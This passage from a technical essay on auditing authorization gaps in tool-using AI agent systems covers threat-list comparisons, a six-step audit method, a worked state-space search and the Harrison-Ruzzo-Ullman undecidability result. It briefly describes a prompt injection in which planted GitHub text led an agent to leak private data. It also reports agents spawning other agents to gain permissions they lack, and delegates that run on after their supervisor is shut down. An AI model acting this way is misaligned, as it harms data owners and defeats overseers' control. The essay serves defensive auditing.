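| Weak identity | Identity spoofing | None |
| Unbound identity | Poor isolation between tenants; session hijacking | No link between a call and what authorized it |
| Lost requester | Confused deputy | Confused deputy; no link between a call and what authorized it |
| Missing check | No entry of its own | No authentication for individual tools |
| Linked resources | Tool chaining; data exfiltration; path traversal | None |
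| Stale decision | Tools that change after approval | No link between a call and what authorized it |
| Permitted sequence | Tool chaining, in part | None |
| Weakening check | None | None |

MCP-38 is much broader than the eight classes of gap. Only eight of its 38 threats are in its access control group, and many of the others, such as poisoned tool descriptions and compromised software packages, are ways for an attacker to influence an agent. A context gap can exist without an attacker, so a list built around what an attacker controls is likely to miss some gaps.

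The lists also count incidents differently. Shen and colleagues describe one, much like the incident Invariant Labs demonstrated, in which planted text in a public GitHub repository led an agent to leak private data. They cite it as evidence for three separate threats: the planted instructions, the chaining of harmless tools, and the leak itself. The table of classes counts it as one gap, because private data reached a wider audience. Separating the threats is more useful to an engineer choosing defences, since a filter for planted text and a monitor for outgoing data are different products. The table is more useful for checking whether any route to the data remains, because an agent could still leak the data by accident after the planted text was removed.

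Missing checks appear in MCP-38 only as an example under identity spoofing, where a registry verifies remote servers but exempts any server labelled "local". The OpenClaw flaws suggest that missing checks deserve a separate entry. Shen and colleagues' advice on protecting session identifiers also needs updating, because the July 2026 version of the protocol removed them.

Three of the failures listed by Otsuka and colleagues affect how serious a gap is or how easy it is to notice. Concentrating many tools behind one server increases the damage from a break-in, showing an agent tools it shouldn't know about increases the number of tools that hostile text can target, and scattering logs across tools makes misuse hard to trace. A server can require a separate scope for each operation, and a gateway can check each tool's name, so their claim that an agent gains access to every tool once it logs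 in to a server is too strong.

The most useful entry for an auditor in Otsuka and colleagues' list is the missing link between a tool call and the consent or policy decision that authorized it. They treat this mainly as a problem for accountability after the fact, but it also affects enforcement. If a log had connected the overnight export to the contractor only the next morning, it would have been too late to stop the export.

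### An audit in six steps

1. List the effects that the owner withholds, and from whom. "A contractor obtains a restricted file" is an effect, while "export" is only one action that can cause it.
2. List every path to each effect.
3. Record the engine's decision for each path in each context.
4. List the moves that each principal can make, and the steps that other programs take by themselves, such as running a queue at night.
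5. Search for a chain of moves that leads from a principal's starting position to an effect withheld from them.
6. Send identical requests in different contexts to a test copy of the system, and compare the answers and the effects.

Working backwards from the system that holds the files or the money is safer than listing paths from the documentation, which usually describes only the paths people are meant to use. The auditor finds every account that can reach that system, then every program that can use one of those accounts, then everyone who can send requests to those programs. In the contractor's company, this leads from the restricted folder to the service account, then to the job queue, then to the contractors.

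*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping two graphs, one showing who passes authority to whom and the other showing where information comes from and where it can go. Both graphs supply moves. The contractor's job is a chain in the authority graph. The guest's message in the smart home passes no authority, so it appears only in the information graph.

Waiting, switching channels and delegating are the obvious moves. The cases add starting a new session, retrying after an error, using a second name for a resource, and renewing a token. Agents that can start other agents need particular care. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and launches another agent to act for it. It also describes delegates that keep running after somebody has shut down their supervising agent, an example of a stale decision.

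The last step is necessary because the first five examine only a description of the system. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make the same distinction between their tools and a live deployment. An exhaustive check of a model shows whether the model has a property, but not whether the program that customers run matches it. An audit of the policy shows whether it contains the intended restrictions, but not whether the system keeps a complete record of who influenced each action.

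One of their proofs also suggests a test. They imagine two identical documents, one written by somebody with permission for an action and the other by somebody without it. A defence that sees only the text must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. An auditor can plant two such documents and check that the system's answers differ. The auditor should also send a request with a fact missing, one just after revoking a right, and several at the same moment. As in the test for OpenClaw's pairing, the auditor has to check the effects afterwards as well as the answers.

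### The search on the contractor's company

The contractor's company is small enough to search by hand. At any moment its state consists of three facts:

- the time, which is day or night
- the queued job, which is none, the public folder or the restricted folder
- the folders whose files the contractor holds, which can be neither, either one or both

That makes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible states. The search starts in the daytime with an empty queue and a contractor who holds nothing. Five kinds of step can change the state:

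- time passes, from day to night or from night to day
- the contractor exports the public folder, by day only
- the contractor queues a job for the public folder, by day and with an empty queue
- the contractor queues a job for the restricted folder, under the same conditions
- the service account runs the queued job at night and sends the files to the contractor

In each round, the search applies every permitted step to the states found in the previous round and keeps any new states. It stops when it reaches a forbidden state, which here means any state in which the contractor holds restricted files, or when a round produces no new states.

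After the repair, each job includes the name of whoever queued it. The engine runs the job only if the contractor also has access to that folder, and it applies the office-hours condition to the time the job was queued. A job that fails this check leaves the queue without producing any files.

| Steps taken | New states before the repair | New states after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
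| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3, one of them forbidden | 2 |
| 4 | Search already stopped | 0 |

Before the repair, the search finds a forbidden state after three steps: the contractor queues the restricted folder, night falls, and the service account runs the job. The search checks shorter chains first, so this is the shortest chain that reaches a forbidden state. The service account takes the last step without further action by the contractor, so a search limited to the contractor's own requests would have missed this chain.

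After the repair, the search finds 12 reachable states in total. The contractor holds no restricted files in any of them, so no sequence of these steps, however long, can break the invariant. The search also shows that the contractor can still receive the public folder from an overnight job. An auditor should check that intended uses like this still work, because a repair that blocked every job would also pass a search for violations.

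The result depends on which steps are listed. Suppose contractors can also set the mark that lets the nightly backup run without a requester. Adding this step to the list makes a forbidden state reachable in three steps again, even with the repair in place.

The requester's name therefore has to come from a source that the contractor can't alter. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires a cryptographic record that traces each agent's authority back to a person's grant. One company can build this for its own queue. It is harder when agents from several organizations pass work along because no production-ready standard lets every service on the way verify the whole chain, according to Otsuka and colleagues. Services also lack common names for permissions, so a program can't check that each step has narrowed the permissions.

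### Too many contexts to list

Real policies depend on far more than a folder and a time of day. If the context has ten attributes and each can take four values, the number of contexts is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

At a millisecond per decision, checking them all takes about 17 minutes for one principal, one action and one resource. With 100 principals, 20 actions and 50 resources, the same check takes more than three years.

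Symbolic methods avoid most of this work by treating many contexts as one. If a rule tests only the time and the channel, the other eight attributes can't change its result, so 4² = 16 cases cover all 1,048,576 contexts. An SMT solver can do the same for attributes with far more values, such as the amounts in AgentCore's refund rules.

An auditor who replays requests on a live system can't use this shortcut, because the point is to observe the real program. The auditor can instead start from a normal context and change one or two attributes at a time. Changing each attribute alone takes 10 × 3 = 30 requests, and changing every pair takes another 45 × 9 = 405. With the original, that makes 436 requests for each combination of principal, action and resource. These requests reveal any gap that opens after one or two changes, but can miss a gap that requires three or more.

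A search through moves can also grow too large to finish, so researchers sometimes limit its length. The evaluator that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt built explores every behaviour of a finite model up to a set number of steps. A search limited to ten steps may miss a violation at the eleventh. The search of the contractor's company did not have this limitation, because it ran until no new states remained.

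### Why no program can check every system

Any search through a finite set of contexts and moves will finish, given enough time. But when moves can create new users, agents or files without limit, no program can decide in every case whether somebody could gain a right, as Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

They represented a system's permissions as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell contains the subject's rights to the object. A command changes the matrix by first testing whether certain rights are present and then performing operations of six kinds: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it.

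A command leaks a right r if it enters r into a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is safe for r if no sequence of commands leaks r. Their main theorem is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every system of this kind, every starting matrix and every right, whether the matrix is safe for that right.

The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and an "own" right links it to the next one. The cell's symbol and the machine's current state are both represented as rights that a subject holds to itself. Each step of the machine becomes a command, which creates a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that could always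 decide safety could therefore predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible.

The answer changes when the commands are more limited:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes |
| No command creates a subject or an object | Yes, but possibly very slowly |
| No command removes a right, a subject or an object | No |
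| None | No |

Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* attributes the result for systems that never remove anything to a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo. The other results are from the 1976 paper.

Safety is decidable for mono-operational systems, whose commands perform one operation each, because a command can't both create something and assign rights to it. Later commands can test a subject or object only for the rights in its row and column, so creating many new ones adds nothing that existing ones couldn't provide. This limits how long the shortest leaking sequence can be, and a program can try every sequence up to that length. Harrison and colleagues admitted that the case isn't very realistic. Even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations.

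In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in this proof, which several textbooks had copied. The proof assumed that one can ignore commands that delete things. But if every cell already contains r, no command can enter r anywhere new until another command deletes it. Their corrected proof shows that safety is still decidable for mono-operational systems.

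They also questioned the definition, because deleting a right and entering it again in the same cell counts as a leak. An auditor usually wants to know whether a particular person who starts without a particular right to a particular object could gain it. Tripunitara and Li showed that no algorithm can always decide this version either. This problem is similar to searching for a context gap, with "this contractor can read this folder" as the right.

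Analyzing single requests avoids the problem because it doesn't consider how permissions might change. In the matrix, checking what somebody may do now means reading one cell. Cedar's solver has a harder task because it covers every possible request, but each request still gets one decision under fixed policies, with no commands run and no new subjects created. Its proofs therefore don't cover the overnight job.

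The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular system. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to one about grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can determine for every grammar whether any sentence has two readings, but people have proved that individual grammars have no such sentences. They also pointed out that real systems have limited resources, which makes safety decidable in principle, though the check can still take far too long.

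Agents bring practical systems closer to the difficult case because an agent that starts another agent and gives it permissions combines two operations that mono-operational systems keep separate, and the new agent may be able to do the same. A company can make the search finite by limiting how many agents, sessions and tokens may exist at once. The audit is then valid only while that limit holds, and the company has to repeat the search if it raises the limit or adds a new kind of move.
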